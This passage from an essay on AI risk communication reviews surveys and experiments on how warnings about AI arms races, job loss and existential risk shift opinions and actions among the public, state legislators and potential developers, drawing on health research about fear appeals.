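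Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed opinions. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect, which is some evidence that messages about a race don't easily make people favor one. But every respondent had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that news by itself. The Hawking article also described the danger and had no clear effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to the wording of that one article, Musk's fame or chance.

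Respondents often didn't see cooperating with China and investing more in military AI as alternatives. Of those who wanted to cooperate, 29% also wanted to invest more, and the answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. The Musk article made readers more likely to see a conflict between the two policies. GovAI concluded that anyone who wants to warn about the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

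Opinion polls from 2026 fit that conclusion. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and the results broadly matched the White House's talk of a race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Both answers can be sincere, because people can value leadership and still prefer stricter rules when the two conflict. The two surveys used different samples, though, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

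Fear of AI is also linked to support for building it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. They expected people who thought AI was risky to oppose these uses, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. This looks like the reaction Karnofsky fears in officials, but among ordinary people. Nobody in the survey received a warning, though, so it doesn't show that warnings cause the reaction. Some respondents may also give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which would make ratings of risk and support rise together.

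In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied behaviour instead of opinions. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a personal risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on what their opponents did and on fear of falling behind.

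So a warning that describes the danger vividly and also says that a rival is close may partly cancel its own effect. But the game leaves out the most important feature of the warnings. Each player's unsafe choices endanger only that player, whereas the usual fear about self-improving AI is that one developer's mistake would harm everyone. Nobody can avoid that risk by playing safe alone, which gives players less reason to be careful.

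### An experiment with legislators

The best evidence about officials comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. The emails also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. The study measured who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

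Emails that told stories increased legislators' engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information increased it by 28%, compared with emails that only described the organization. According to The Living Library, the stories included growing competition between the United States and China and the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Legislators responded as much to messages about ethics as to messages about competition, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true in both parties.

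This counts against the idea that officials care only about staying ahead. It is weaker evidence about Karnofsky's fear, which is mainly about national security, because state legislators don't command armies and a mistaken arrest is much easier to picture than an AI that escapes control. A click also shows only interest, so a legislator who clicked on the story about China might have gone on to support either a research subsidy or a treaty.

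### Which dangers move people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether headlines about AI wiping out humanity make people care less about present problems. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through an online panel. Some people read five headlines about catastrophic risks, each with a few lines of text. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none.

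Headlines about AI catastrophes raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about extinction whatever people had read.

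A quarter of a point is a small shift, but it came from only a few lines of text, and people who read such headlines every week might shift further. The studies measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition on responsible AI, but not whether readers wanted to build AI or invest in it. They therefore show that warnings can raise concern a little among ordinary readers, but not whether the same headlines also made anyone more ambitious.

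Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages by how likely they were to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

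Trippenbach and colleagues offer reasons for the low ranking, and one applies directly to acceleration warnings. They say people underestimate exponential growth even when they know about the bias, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, and they take this as a reason to campaign on jobs and children. But they compared the messages only with one another, so the one that came last may still move people more than no message would.

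Soares's objection, that rules about chatbots and jobs would do little to stop superintelligence, still applies to a campaign of this kind. Another problem is that the most popular warning, that AI will soon replace many workers, also advertises AI to employers. An investor could learn more from it about how profitable AI could be than from a warning about extinction, so the message that best mobilizes the public may also be among the most attractive to AI developers. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

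It is also risky to infer what people will do from their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 people talked to AI models. The experiments measured changes in attitudes as well as actions such as signing real petitions and donating money. The conversations affected both, but the size of the effect on attitudes did not correlate with the size of the effect on behaviour. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour also changed it more than the best strategy for changing attitudes did. If written warnings work in the same way, the headlines that worry people most won't necessarily get them to act.

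### Fear without a remedy

Health researchers have studied for decades why frightened people sometimes do nothing. One widely used theory is the extended parallel process model, which Witte proposed in 1992. As *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarizes it, people who feel threatened and able to act tend to protect themselves, while people who feel threatened but helpless may deny or avoid the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, calls the first response danger control, in which a person deals with the threat, and the second fear control, in which the person deals only with the unpleasant feeling.

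A smoker who is frightened by a warning and believes that she can quit may try to. If she thinks quitting is impossible, she can feel better only by turning the page, doubting the science or getting annoyed with the people who wrote the warning. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious listeners similarly stopped paying attention, became aggressive towards the speaker, or forgot and played down the message.

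Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccination messages, cites a large meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found that fear appeals can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially in certain circumstances. The study adds that they seem to succeed more often when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting a vaccine, than a repeated one. But it also describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some critics think fear works only in very rare cases.

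There is especially little evidence on what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine.

If the model also holds for AI, it gives a reason why ambitious readers might respond more often than cautious ones. Individuals have no equivalent of a vaccine against self-improving AI, so an ordinary reader who takes the warning seriously can do little except worry or avoid the subject. An engineer or investor who sees AI as a contest can act immediately. The table gives some examples.

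| What the warning emphasizes | What an ambitious reader can do straight away | What a cautious reader can do straight away |
|---|---|---|
| AI may soon do most AI research | Join or fund a developer | Very little |
| AI will replace many workers | Invest in software that replaces staff | Retrain, or support a union's campaign |
| A rival country is close to building it | Ask for public money to go faster | Ask lawmakers for a treaty or export controls |
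| AI could escape whoever builds it | Very little, except hold back | Ask lawmakers to require tests before release |

The table also suggests that a writer could reduce the imbalance by ending the warning with a specific, one-off request that a reader believes might work, such as signing a letter or voting for a candidate who supports a particular bill. The letter from AI company employees made such a request, and anyone who agreed with it could sign in a minute. But most proposed remedies for self-improving AI are laws and treaties, and a reader may reasonably doubt that one signature will bring them about. The model would predict less avoidance in a country where lawmakers had already acted on such requests.

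### Ordinary readers and rare ones

These experiments measure the average response of ordinary people or of legislators' offices, so they would probably not detect an effect on the few readers who could do the most harm. If one person in 10,000 could plausibly start a frontier developer, the 10,800 people Hoes and Gilardi recruited would include about one such person, who would be in just one of the four groups. If the headlines convinced that person to start a company, the average would hardly change.

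In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues remark that members of the AI safety community, who acted on early warnings of mortal danger, seem unusual in being able to face such messages and stay effective. So warnings of mortal danger, which ranked last with the public, may have recruited much of the safety field. Recruiting researchers and winning votes may require quite different warnings, even though each group can read the warnings meant for the other.

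An experiment on ambitious readers would have to identify them by asking questions before anyone reads a warning. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answered four such questions, but these covered AI's risks, its predictability, regulation and international cooperation, not ambition.

The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. Suppose 1% of ambitious readers normally take some step towards building AI and a warning doubles this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 ambitious people who read the warning and 2,300 who didn't. If one adult in 100 is ambitious enough to count, they would have to screen about 460,000 adults. Even this would show only what the typical ambitious reader does. There have been too few founders of frontier developers for any experiment on them.

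Researchers could learn more about how influential people respond by studying those who work near them. Schiff and Schiff showed that legislators' offices will respond to emails, and someone could run a similar experiment with defence officials, venture capitalists or engineers at AI companies. No one seems to have published one testing acceleration warnings on any of these groups, so the evidence about them consists of testimony. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

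If Sacks is right, officials in Washington respond much more strongly to messages about an AI race than the voters in the polls do. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar gap between people in power and the public, though a coalition of artists that campaigns for limits on AI commissioned the poll. A warning could therefore make most readers more careful while a few officials conclude only that China might get there first.

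Average opinion still limits what a few ambitious people can do. A founder has to hire hundreds of engineers, some of whom will refuse to work for someone who seems reckless, and an elected official who wants to race ahead on AI faces voters who may prefer stricter rules. A warning that makes 10,000 ordinary readers slightly more cautious may restrain one ambitious person more than anything the writer could have said to him directly.
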